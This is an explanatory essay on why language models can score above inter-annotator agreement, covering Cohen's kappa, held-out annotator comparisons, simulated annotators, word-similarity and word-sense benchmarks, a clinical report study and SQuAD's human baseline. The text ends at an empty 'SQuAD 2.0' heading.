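# When models agree with reference labels more than human annotators agree with each other

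## Annotator agreement, reference labels and the idea of a human ceiling

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are sets of items with reference labels that count as the correct answers. For many benchmarks, these labels come from human judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic or which meaning a word has in a sentence. People disagree about such things, and models now often match the reference labels more closely than human annotators match each other. Suppose two annotators agree on 82% of the items, while a model matches the reference labels on 90%. These percentages usually measure different things. Calling the model superhuman assumes they measure the same thing, and so does suspecting a mistake because the model seems to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

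### How judgements become a score

The builders of a labelled benchmark collect items, write guidelines and recruit annotators to label the items. An annotator may be a trained linguist or a crowdworker who spends ten minutes on the job. Some builders use one annotator's answer for each item. Others collect several answers per item and combine them by taking the most common answer (the majority label) or, for ratings on a scale, the mean. The result is the reference label, which the benchmark treats as correct. It can differ from the true label, the answer that is actually right, and some items have no single right answer.

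A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer equals the reference label. Raw agreement is the same sum done for two annotators: the share of items to which both give the same label. Some of that agreement comes from luck, especially when one label is much commoner than the others. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement one would expect if both annotators kept their own proportions of each label but handed the labels out at random. Take 100 comments and two annotators, A and B:

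| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: toxic** | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| **A: not toxic** | 9 | 61 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 21 + 61 = 82 comments, so p_o is 0.82. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of the comments, so kappa is 0.24 / 0.42, or about 0.57. If toxic comments are rarer, and each annotator marks only ten of the hundred as toxic with just one in common, they still agree on 82 comments. But they would also agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is zero.

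A kappa of 0.57 and an accuracy of 90% are therefore on different scales, and the gap between them means very little. Such comparisons are still common. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, note that researchers conventionally report agreement between people as kappa and the model's performance as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of the positives that it finds). They consider the comparison defensible where chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators pick out phrases from a long text, but it isn't defensible for yes-or-no labels.

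Much of the research on disagreement uses a task called natural language inference. The annotator or model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the first sentence is "A woman is walking three dogs in heavy rain" and the second is "The dogs are wet", two careful readers can understand both sentences correctly and still disagree. One will answer entailment because dogs get wet in heavy rain, and the other will answer neutral because the dogs might be wearing coats.

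### Three quantities that pass for one

Discussions of human performance tend to conflate three measurements: how well two annotators agree with each other, how well one annotator agrees with a reference that combines several people's labels, and how well the model agrees with that reference.

Two annotators can agree with each other less often than each of them is right. Suppose every item in a yes-or-no task has a true label, and two annotators each get 90% of items right and make their mistakes independently. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. The annotators in the opening example, who agreed 82% of the time, could therefore each be 90% accurate. If the reference labels were all true, a model that matched 90% of them would be exactly as accurate as either annotator.

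If three of these annotators vote, their majority label is right on 97.2% of items. A fourth annotator, who had no vote, matches it on 87.8%. An annotator who did vote matches it on 91%, because that annotator's own answer helped to determine it. A model that always gave the true label would score 97.2%. Depending on the procedure, "human agreement" for the same group of people is 82%, 87.8% or 91%. Only the 87.8% can be fairly compared with the model's score, since the model had no vote either. This figure is a held-out annotator score, meaning the agreement of one annotator with a reference built only from other annotators. Real annotators tend to mislabel the same hard items, so the gaps in real data will differ in size.

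WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people rated for how closely the words are related, is one of the few older datasets with all three measurements in print. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015), in *SimLex-999*, computed the two human figures from the individual ratings. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two lists of ratings put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Two annotators correlated at 0.611 on average. One annotator against the mean of all the others reached 0.756. A model from 2012 had a published score of 0.713 against the mean of everyone. It beat people by ten points or lost to them by four, depending on which human figure one picks. (Hill and colleagues also ran that model's published word vectors themselves and got only 0.623, so even the ten points are shaky.)

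### Where the ceiling came from

The claim that no model can score above inter-annotator agreement, the agreement ceiling for short, has an early and more careful version in work on word sense disambiguation. This task is to decide which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended, for instance whether "sentence" refers to a string of words or a prison term. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, had two programs that seemed to work well, but they had no good way to show it. They wanted lower and upper bounds on performance to compare the programs against.

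They based the floor on a hypothetical program that ignores context and always picks a word's most common meaning. It would be right about 75% of the time on ambiguous words. They used agreement among human judges for the ceiling because they considered it "the limit of our ability to measure performance". The best data they found came from a 1990 experiment by Julia Jorgensen, in which nine people sorted sentences by the meaning of a noun. The sorters' agreement, converted to a percentage, was 68%.

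That puts the ceiling below the floor, since a program that never looks at the sentence would score above it. The ceiling makes sense as a limit on measurement rather than on what programs can do, because with judges this inconsistent, nobody could show that a good program was better than a trivial one. Gale and colleagues read it that way and changed the task in response. They gave five judges (themselves and two colleagues) 82 pairs of lines from an encyclopedia and asked only whether a word had the same meaning in both. On average, a judge agreed with the majority on 96.8% of the pairs.

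The 68% and the 96.8% are different quantities. Jorgensen's 68% is agreement between people, while the 96.8% is a judge's agreement with a majority that includes the judge's own vote. The counts for each judge imply that two judges agreed on about 94% of pairs. The easier task still explains most of the jump, but comparisons mixed these two quantities from early on.

In part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on), Gale and colleagues put agreement between judges at about 95% and observed that most programs were at or near that limit. They took this as a sign that the experiments needed refining, rather than as evidence that the problem was solved.

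Later writers were less cautious. By 2015, Hill and colleagues described treating inter-annotator agreement as the upper limit for automated performance as common practice. Richie and colleagues found the claim in journals of medicine and psychology as well as computational linguistics, in lecture notes from Pittsburgh, Edinburgh and the City University of New York, and in slides by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, who wrote a standard textbook of the field. The claim persisted even though Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen had published counter-examples in 2017. Richie and colleagues suspect that writers use the word "ceiling" in two senses. Some mean a strict bound, and others mean only that a task on which people disagree a lot will probably be hard for models too. The weaker claim is reasonable, and it may have made the strict one seem more credible. For decades, most models also did fall short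 of human agreement, so few results contradicted the strict claim.

### A dataset built because of the ceiling

Beliefs about ceilings affect what researchers spend money on. Hill and colleagues, for example, built SimLex-999 partly because models had reached human agreement on WordSim-353 and on an older set of 65 word pairs, where the best model correlated with the ratings at 0.86 and human agreement was 0.85. By the usual rule, these datasets could no longer measure improvement. But Hill and colleagues doubted that the underlying problem was close to solved, since no program could yet write a trustworthy dictionary.

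Hill and colleagues also complained that the old ratings measured the wrong thing, which I think is the better objection. WordSim-353 gives "coffee" and "cup" a higher score than "car" and "train" because its instructions did not clearly distinguish words that are alike from words that merely go together. So they paid 500 English speakers to rate new pairs strictly for similarity, with about 50 people rating each pair. Agreement between two raters was 0.67 and the best model scored 0.414, so models again had room to improve before reaching the human ceiling.

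It lasted about a year. In *SimVerb-3500*, Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016) list a system that scored 0.74 on SimLex-999 using hand-made lexical resources (the best system that learned from text alone scored 0.56). They then reused the ceiling argument to justify a new set of 3,500 verb pairs. Their figures, and those of Hill and colleagues for WordSim-353, are as follows. All are Spearman correlations, and WS-Sim is a subset of WordSim-353 that other researchers had picked out to test similarity.

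| Dataset | Annotator against annotator | Annotator against the mean of the others | Best model against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| WS-Sim | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.41 in 2015, 0.74 in 2016 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

On WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, the best model scores above the agreement between two annotators but below the agreement of one annotator with the rest, so the second comparison would have shown room for progress on both. Richie and colleagues go further and argue that if agreement between annotators is no bound at all, the older datasets could have gone on guiding research, and there was less need to pay for SimLex-999. That seems right as a response to the argument from the ceiling, but it doesn't address the complaint about coffee and cups, which would have justified a new dataset by itself.

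The WS-Sim row is the exception, because the model beats both human figures there. But Hill and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't capture similarity would still do well on WS-Sim if it captured which words are associated. The subset contains no pairs of associated but dissimilar words, which such a model would wrongly rate as similar.

In *Breaking Through the 80% Glass Ceiling*, Bevilacqua and Navigli (2020) reported an F1 of 80.1 for word sense disambiguation on the combined English test sets, passing the task's often-quoted limit of about 80%. They added that the task was still far from solved.

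### What a score above agreement might mean

There are at least three ways to read such a score, and they can all be partly true of the same model.

The model's labels may be less noisy than a person's. Annotators get tired, misread a sentence or click the wrong box, and a model that learns from thousands of labels by many people can average out much of this noise. If so, a model score above human agreement means that the model is closer to the true labels than a typical annotator is.

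The model may instead have learned the annotators' habits, which are regular ways of labelling or writing items that come from the people and not from the task. If the annotators of a toxicity dataset mark every comment with a swear word as toxic, even friendly banter, then a model that does the same will match the reference labels very well. A newcomer who reads the comments carefully will match them less well. The model is better than the newcomer at predicting those annotators' labels, but that isn't evidence that it has a good grasp of toxicity.

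The remaining possibility is that the human and model scores were measured under different conditions. The human figure might be agreement between two people, while the model's is agreement with a combined reference. People may have had a page of instructions, while the model had a hundred thousand training examples. Even a published human baseline, the score that a benchmark reports for people, depends on how it was measured. For example, the baseline for the question-answering benchmark SQuAD came from crowdworkers.

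Estimates of a human ceiling can depend heavily on procedure. In word sense disambiguation, the 80% limit was the highest agreement on record between annotators. Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, asked an expert linguist to check the existing labels on 5,523 of the test items. The linguist left 72.6% of them unchanged and added a further acceptable meaning to another 9.4%, which makes 82%. Excluding the items where the fault lay in the dictionary or in the preparation of the text raises the figure to 91.1%, which Maru and colleagues propose as a new human ceiling. This procedure favours people, because the linguist could see the existing label and did not have to choose one unaided.

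The systems' scores also depend on which words are counted. The best of the seven systems that Maru and colleagues examined scored 80.7 on the full test set, where 1,301 of the 7,253 words have only one possible meaning, so a system cannot get them wrong. On the ambiguous words that remained after the review, it scored 78.3 against the original labels. In a sentence about banks "battling against a strong wind" in the American market, the same system chose the literal meaning of "wind", "air moving from an area of high pressure to an area of low pressure".

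## Simulated annotators: how a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

On a real benchmark, nobody knows all the true labels, so it is hard to tell whether a model that exceeds human agreement is more accurate than the annotators or has learned their labeling habits. With simulated annotators, we choose the true labels, so we can measure accuracy directly. Simple arithmetic then shows that a model can exceed human agreement while being less accurate than every annotator.

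### Two labels and independent errors

In the earlier example, each annotator is right on 90% of the items in a yes-or-no task and makes mistakes independently of the others, so two annotators agree on 82%.

Now three annotators vote on each item. All three are right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of items. Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 24.3%, multiplying by 3 because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority label is right in both cases, so it is right on 97.2% of items and wrong on 2.8%.

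A model that is right on a share *m* of the items matches this majority when both are right and also when both are wrong, since with two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. If the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes, its expected score is

score = *m* × 0.972 + (1 − *m*) × 0.028

A model that is right 84% of the time agrees with the reference labels at a rate of 0.8165 + 0.0045, or 82.1%. This is just above human agreement, although the model makes 16 mistakes per hundred items and each annotator makes ten. A model that is right 87% of the time scores 84.9%, comfortably above human agreement, but is still less accurate than every annotator.

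For the held-out annotator, the same formula with *m* = 0.9 gives 0.8748 + 0.0028, or 87.8%. The 84%-accurate model scores almost six points lower, which is close to the true gap in accuracy. The held-out comparison therefore correctly ranks the model below the annotators here, while comparing its score with the 82% agreement between annotators ranks it above them.

The result changes if the reference label comes from a single annotator. The model's score is then *m* × 0.9 + (1 − *m*) × 0.1. A model exactly as accurate as the annotators (*m* = 0.9) is in effect a second annotator, so it scores 82%, the same as two annotators score against each other. A model passes 82% only if it is more accurate than they are. The model with 84% accuracy scores 77.2%, and a perfect model scores 90%.

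| Reference label | Reference is right | Held-out annotator scores | Accuracy a model needs to pass 82% | Perfect model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 90% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 87.8% | 83.9% | 97.2% |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 89.3% | 82.6% | 99.1% |
| True label | 100% | 90% | 82% | 100% |

The fourth column implies that when benchmark builders collect more labels per item, they improve the reference but also make it easier for a model to beat the agreement between two annotators. If a benchmark has five careful annotators per item and a published agreement figure of 82%, a model with 83% accuracy can look superhuman.

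All of this assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Real annotators struggle with the same items, and on those items the majority may be wrong much more often than 2.8% of the time.

### Ratings on a scale

For numerical ratings, psychologists worked out the equivalent calculation more than a century ago. Suppose each rating is a true score plus some random error, and two equally careful raters correlate at 0.64. Each rater's error multiplies the correlation by the same factor, which must be 0.8 because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A model that predicts the true score perfectly adds no error of its own, so the factor applies only once. It correlates with a single rater at 0.80, the square root of the correlation between raters.

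In general:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how well each would correlate with an independent repeat of itself. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of the true correlation. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation, and Charles Spearman published it in 1904. Traub (1997) recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* that Spearman applied it to the statistician Karl Pearson's finding that brothers' mental abilities correlate at about 0.5, and raised the figure to 0.8. Pearson was furious and pointed out that the formula sometimes gives correlations above 1, which is impossible. Spearman replied that sampling error could cause this and that one should then write down 1.

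William Brown, another early critic, made the better objection that errors of measurement aren't random, and in 1913 he published data that he took to prove it. Spearman answered that the formula covers only accidental errors, and that an investigator who finds linked errors should design a better experiment. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but a benchmark builder with a fixed budget and set of labels usually can't run a better experiment.

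Foremen's ratings of workers are unreliable, so *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook on choosing staff, recommended judging an aptitude test's correlation with those ratings against √(R₁ × R₂) rather than 1, where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the test and the ratings. This ceiling also reflects human disagreement, but it is higher than the agreement ceiling. If raters correlate at 0.64, the agreement ceiling for a model is 0.64, while a perfectly reliable test could reach 0.80 under the handbook's rule.

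When the reference is the mean of several raters, their errors partly cancel. If R is the correlation between two raters, the mean of *k* raters has reliability *k*R / (1 + (*k* − 1)R), so three raters who correlate at 0.64 have a mean with reliability 0.84. A perfect predictor can correlate with that mean at 0.92, and a held-out rater at 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.73. As the number of raters grows, the held-out rater's correlation with the mean approaches 0.80 and the perfect predictor's approaches 1.

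The word-similarity datasets allow only a rough check, because they report rank correlations and the formula is for Pearson correlations. On WordSim-353, two annotators correlated at 0.61. The square root of that is 0.78, close to the published correlation of 0.76 between one annotator and the mean of the others. The square root and the published figure are 0.82 and 0.78 for SimLex-999, and 0.92 and 0.86 for SimVerb-3500. WS-Sim doesn't fit. The formula gives up to 0.82, but the published figure is 0.65, which is lower even than the agreement between two annotators. Equally careful raters with independent errors would not produce that, so either the assumptions fail badly on this subset or the two published figures come from different sets of ratings.

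### A model that learns from two inconsistent annotators

So far we have used a formula with an assumed value for the model's accuracy. Richie and colleagues trained models to test whether a model can exceed human agreement when it learns only from two annotators' inconsistent labels.

Each item in their first experiment is a single number *x*, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. An annotator labels the item positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 50% when *x* is 0 and 73% when *x* is 1. Two such annotators label the same 100 test items, and each labels a different half of 1,000 training items. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the probability of a label, learns from the pooled training labels and then labels the test items. Richie and colleagues measure the model's agreement with each annotator and average the two results. They use the same measure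 for agreement between the annotators, and they repeat the whole experiment 100 times.

The model's F1 was 0.67 on average, against 0.58 between the annotators. On kappa the gap was wider, about 0.35 against 0.16.

For example, when *x* is 1, each annotator says "positive" 73% of the time, so the two agree on 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, of such items. The model always labels these items "positive", so it matches each annotator on 73% of them. Averaged over the whole bell curve, always giving the likelier label produces a kappa of 0.35. The model had therefore reached the highest score possible with these annotators, which was more than twice the supposed ceiling.

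Both annotators in this experiment follow the same rule, so they could be one person labeling everything twice. Richie and colleagues note that a person's agreement with their own earlier labels is therefore not a ceiling either.

The second experiment makes the annotators and the model more realistic in four ways:

- The annotators may have different thresholds, so that one of them calls an item positive more readily than the other.
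- They may be more consistent. At *x* = 0.5, the least consistent annotators say "positive" 62% of the time and the most consistent 95%.
- They may respond to a second number that the model never sees, as when people catch a tone of voice that a transcript leaves out.
- The model may draw its answers at random in line with its estimated probabilities, which takes away the advantage of never wavering.

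A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other when the annotators use different thresholds. Suppose two annotators apply their thresholds without error, but one labels everything above −0.25 positive and the other everything above +0.25. They disagree on the items in between, about 20% of the total, and so agree on 80%. A model that learns from both settles on a threshold near zero. It disagrees with each annotator on only half of the items in between, and so agrees with each on 90%. It is hard to call the model more accurate than the annotators, because the setup doesn't define a correct threshold. For items with more than one defensible answer, the best attainable score depends on how the annotators' answers are distributed, and can't be estimated from the earlier calculations with a 90%-accurate annotator.

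In the combination that Richie and colleagues single out as realistic, the annotators are consistent, have a kappa of 0.61 and use slightly different thresholds, while the model lacks a little of the information they have. The model still agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other. Richie and colleagues ran each of 54 combinations 400 times and found this result in 46 of them.

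In all eight exceptions the model is missing the second number, and in seven of them it also draws its answers at random. In the eighth, the model always gives the likelier label but still agrees with the annotators less than they agree with each other. These annotators are as consistent as the experiment allows and share one threshold, so the model has little noise to average out and no differing thresholds to compromise between. The missing number also has its largest weight in this case, so the model's lack of it decides the result.

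Richie and colleagues chose the weights of the missing number so that both outcomes would occur, so the 46 out of 54 shouldn't be read as a success rate. The missing number accounts for only about 6% of the variation that the annotators respond to in the realistic condition, and 20% at its largest weight. A program that can't detect sarcasm may be missing much more. The model also learns from the same two annotators who later grade it, so it finds the middle between those two and would match a third annotator with a different threshold less well.

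Richie and colleagues concede that their results may seem obvious, and say they partly agree. They ran the simulations because so many researchers still believed the opposite.

### Twenty published systems above agreement

Real systems had been scoring above human agreement for years. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, used a professional literature search service to look for the origin of the agreement ceiling. They found several papers that asserted it and none that cited a source for it. They then asked the service for counter-examples. A Google Scholar search returned about 100 papers, and reading through them left six, which together reported 20 systems that scored above human agreement.

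Boguslav and Cohen class four of the six papers as biomedical. The tasks include finding particular kinds of entity in clinical notes, identifying heart attacks from health records, detecting deception, and spotting wrongly stressed German words in the speech of French learners. Across the 20 systems, median annotator agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. The systems in Boguslav and Cohen's data that scored below annotator agreement had about the same median agreement, 0.76, but a median score of only 0.59.

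Twenty cases are enough to refute a claim that no system can do something, but they are little evidence of how often it happens, since the search kept only papers in which it had happened. Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the cases aren't flukes, because agreement and system score correlate strongly among them, at 0.81. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because pairs of unrelated numbers will also correlate if one keeps only those in which the second is larger. The correlation over all their systems, whether or not they scored above agreement, is 0.51, and it doesn't have this problem in the same way.

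Some of the 20 also lead partly because of the choice of measure. Most of the papers compare the system's F1 with human agreement, which for deception detection was a kappa between 0.01 and 0.20. Even a mediocre system can get an F1 above 0.20 on a task with two possible answers.

The most convincing cases come from Clinical TempEval, a 2015 competition in which systems picked out the parts of a timeline from Mayo Clinic notes and pathology reports. An adjudicator decided the final labels, so the organisers could measure how well the annotators agreed with the adjudicator as well as with each other. Many systems matched or exceeded the agreement between annotators. A few also exceeded the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator, which is a stricter test and a much fairer comparison because it measures both systems and annotators against the adjudicator's labels.

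Models may also level off at human agreement because they have become as accurate as the annotators. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, took agreement between annotators as an approximate upper bound for programs that judge the sentiment of tweets, and observed that the programs for Polish and Slovenian were close to it. But if each reference label comes from one annotator, a model exactly as accurate as an annotator will score exactly at the level of human agreement, as in the first row of the table above. Such a score doesn't show whether a better model could score higher.

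### When the mistakes have a pattern

The calculations and most of the simulations treat annotators' mistakes as noise. This favours the model in two ways, because it can average the noise out and it gets no credit for copying it. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) examined what happens when mistakes follow a rule that a model can learn.

Reidsma and Carletta questioned a convention in computational linguistics that labels are good enough to use if kappa reaches 0.8, and tolerable from 0.67. They traced it to a remark by Klaus Krippendorff about a different kind of research, in which analysts correlate two hand-labelled variables. To test the convention for machine learning, they generated 3,000 items, each with one of five known true labels and one feature that predicted the label more or less well. They then made 200 corrupted versions of the labels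 to imitate a human annotator, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it twice on the remaining 1,000 items, once against the corrupted labels, which are all a real researcher would have, and once against the true ones.

When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappa. It had not learned the random mistakes, so the usual test, which uses the corrupted labels, counted some of its correct answers as errors. Random disagreement therefore did little harm to what the network learned but lowered its measured performance.

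In the other version, the simulated annotator overused the rarest of the five labels. The network learned to overuse it too, and was scored as correct when it matched the same error in the test labels. Below a certain kappa, its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. That threshold was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly, within the range researchers consider tolerable when the relationship was strong or moderate, and could be above 0.8 when it was weak. So the standard safeguard fails when the real signal is weak, which is when a researcher would most want one.

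Reidsma and Carletta think this kind of mistake is realistic. In a transcript, "yeah" can mean that the listener agrees or only that they are still listening, and an annotator may strongly favor one meaning.

Annotators who rely on the same imperfect cue can agree with each other as often as annotators who make random mistakes. Suppose half the comments in a toxicity dataset contain a swear word. Of the comments with a swear word, 70% are really toxic, compared with 30% of those without one. The annotators go mainly by the swear word: each marks 90% of the comments that have one as toxic and 10% of those that don't, whatever else the comment contains. Two annotators then agree on 82% of comments, with a kappa of 0.64, the same figures as for two annotators who are 90% accurate and make random mistakes on a balanced dataset.

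| | Random mistakes | A shared habit |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree on | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Best model matches one annotator on | 90% | 90% |
| That model is right on | 100% | 70% |
| Each annotator is right on | 90% | 66% |

In the right-hand column, the "best model" is a program that only looks for swear words. A careful reader who judges 90% of the comments correctly would match one of these annotators on only 63% and look much worse than the program. The held-out comparison corrects for the way a reference combines labels, but it can't reveal a habit that all the annotators share, because the held-out annotator comes from the same pool and has it too.

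Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such patterns by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If one annotator keeps labelling rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions, the test should show it. They warn that the test won't catch everything. It doesn't work with only two labels, because every disagreement then consists of one of each, and it can't detect a habit that never causes a disagreement. Both limitations apply to the toxicity example.

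### Low agreement and poor performance

Some evidence supports the weaker form of the ceiling, that models tend to do badly where people disagree. In the first experiment by Richie and colleagues, human agreement and model performance correlated at 0.48 from run to run, and Boguslav and Cohen found a similar correlation of 0.51 over all their systems. *SemClinBr*, a paper on Portuguese clinical notes, quotes a team that annotated clinical text and treated agreement as "an indication of how hard a recognition task is", but denied that it was an upper bound.

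A hospital study did not find even this weaker link. Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, used Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024, to fill in a form for each of 947 Dutch reports from a memory clinic in Rotterdam. The form covered details such as whether the radiologist mentioned a stroke or how far the brain had shrunk. Medical students had filled in the same form by hand. Two of them worked independently on 100 of the reports and then settled their differences with a neuroradiologist.

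The main analysis covers the 17 entries with fixed categories. The model's balanced accuracy, which counts rare and common answers equally, averaged 82% on the ten entries with high agreement (a kappa of at least 0.8), 77% on the five with moderate agreement, and 86% on the two with low agreement. The rank correlation between kappa and the model's accuracy was 0.26, but with 17 entries the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.77, so the data are compatible with both a strong link and none.

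One of those two gives a good reason to distrust kappa for this purpose. Superficial siderosis, a staining of the brain's surface by old bleeding, has the lowest agreement in the main analysis, with a kappa of 0.39. It occurs in one of the 100 double-annotated reports. The published figures fit one student marking four reports, including the true case, and the other marking only the true case, which would mean they agreed on 97 of the 100 reports. The model's scores are consistent with a single false positive. Neither the students nor the model made many errors on this entry, and kappa is low only because positive cases are so rare.

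Mouheb and colleagues also compared the model with the agreed labels and with labels from a randomly chosen student. The model generally scored somewhat higher against the agreed labels, as expected from the arithmetic for a less noisy reference. For most entries, though, the difference was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

The model mostly had different difficulties. It often confused reports that ruled out an abnormality with reports that never mentioned it. When the researchers treated the two as one category, balanced accuracy rose by up to 14 points on entries that many reports leave out.

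## SQuAD: scores above crowdworkers on answer spans

In the simulations, annotators disagreed because they made mistakes or used different thresholds. On the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), annotators often had the same answer in mind but highlighted different words. SQuAD also led to one of the first widely reported claims that machines could read better than people.

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hired crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, so the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A system gets the paragraph and the question and must mark the span.

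### Exact match and token F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues score a marked span in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the span is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system marks "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Precision is 1 because both of the system's words are in the reference, and recall is 0.5 because they cover two of the reference's four counted words. Token F1 is therefore 0.67.

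Each question in the development and test sets has at least three reference answers from different workers. On both measures, the system's span gets its highest score against any of these references, so an extra reference can raise the score but never lower it.

### One reference fewer for people

The worker who wrote each question also gave the first answer. To collect the other answers, Rajpurkar and colleagues showed new workers the paragraph and the question and told them to select the shortest span that answered it. They recommended a pace of five questions every two minutes and paid $9 an hour, which comes to 24 seconds and six cents per question.

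*SQuAD: 100,000+ Questions for Machine Comprehension of Text* calculates a human score by treating the second answer to each question as the human prediction and keeping the rest as references. This compares a held-out annotator with the others, but if a question has three answers, the worker's answer is checked against only two references, while a system's is checked against all three. Naver, a South Korean internet company, hosts a copy of the *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, which confirms that a system's prediction is compared with every answer listed for a question and given the highest resulting score.

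For example, suppose everyone who reads a question knows the answer, but three different spans are acceptable. Workers choose the first span with probability 0.6, the second with 0.3 and the third with 0.1, independently of each other.

A worker who chooses the first span fails to match either of two references only if both of the other workers chose something else, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. That worker therefore matches 84% of the time. The figures for the second and third spans are 51% and 19%. Weighting them by how often workers choose each span gives

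0.6 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 67.6%

With three references, the same calculation gives 78.6%. A model that always chooses the first span fails only if all three workers chose something else, so it scores 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

| | Two references | Three references |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| A model that always marks the commonest span | 84.0% | 93.6% |

SQuAD's procedure would report 67.6% for people and 93.6% for the model, a gap of 26 points. Giving the worker a third reference closes 11 of those points. The other 15 come from learning which span these workers usually mark. The exact shares depend on the order of the changes. If the strategy changes first and the number of references second, the strategy accounts for 16.4 points and the references for 9.6. None of the gap comes from reading the paragraph better, because everyone in the example knows the answer.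 A model that marked spans exactly as unpredictably as a worker would still appear to beat people by 11 points.

A system can learn the convention for choosing answer spans from SQuAD's training set, which has 87,599 answered questions. The crowdworkers were told to choose the shortest span and had 24 seconds per question.

### Why the workers' answers differed

The example has more disagreement than the real dataset, but the disagreement is of the same kind. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that workers' answers differed mostly because some included inessential phrases that others left out, and rarely because the workers fundamentally disagreed about the answer. They illustrate this with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

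On SQuAD's development set, people's token F1 was 95.4% when the answer was a person and 93.9% when it was a date. It fell to 84.5% for clauses and 82.4% for verb phrases, which have more defensible places to start and stop.

Some disagreement was about substance. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 192 of the questions closely, and for 6.1% of them they disagreed with the crowdworker's answer or saw no unique answer. One of these was about "the main goal of criminal punishment", while the paragraph describes crime control through incapacitation and deterrence as "a major goal". For 2.6% of all development and test questions, at least one of the additional workers marked the question as impossible to answer from the paragraph.

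The human score depended on the test set and the method of measurement. People reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set of the first release, version 1.0, and 82.3% and 91.2% on the version 1.1 test set. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar dataset built on news articles, gives a human F1 on SQuAD of 90.5% by SQuAD's own method and 80.7% by a different one. The best published system at the time scored 77.8%, about 13 points below the first figure and 3 below the second.

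### Parity in January 2018

In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft each passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1 by less than half a point. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, the human score itself had risen by more than ten times either lead. Headlines in the general press said that machines could now read better than people.

Whether a system scored above people also depended on the measure. On Stanford's leaderboard in March 2018, QANet, a system from Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon University, was 0.4 points above people on exact match and 2.2 points below them on F1. The earliest listed system to pass people on both measures came from Microsoft in late September 2018.

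Systems probably passed people on exact match before F1 because the two made different kinds of errors. A worker who includes three extra words gets no credit on exact match but keeps most of it on F1, while a system that marks the wrong part of the paragraph usually gets little or nothing on either. People's F1 was 8.9 points higher than their exact match, compared with 6.3 points for QANet, so more of the people's lost points came from near misses. QANet was better at choosing where the span should start and stop, but probably still worse at finding the answer.

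Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, who created SQuAD, acknowledged in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) that systems had passed human exact match, but wrote that these systems were "still far from true language understanding". They also wrote that the human score for version 1.1 was probably too low, because it measured a single worker's answers.

### SQuAD 2.0

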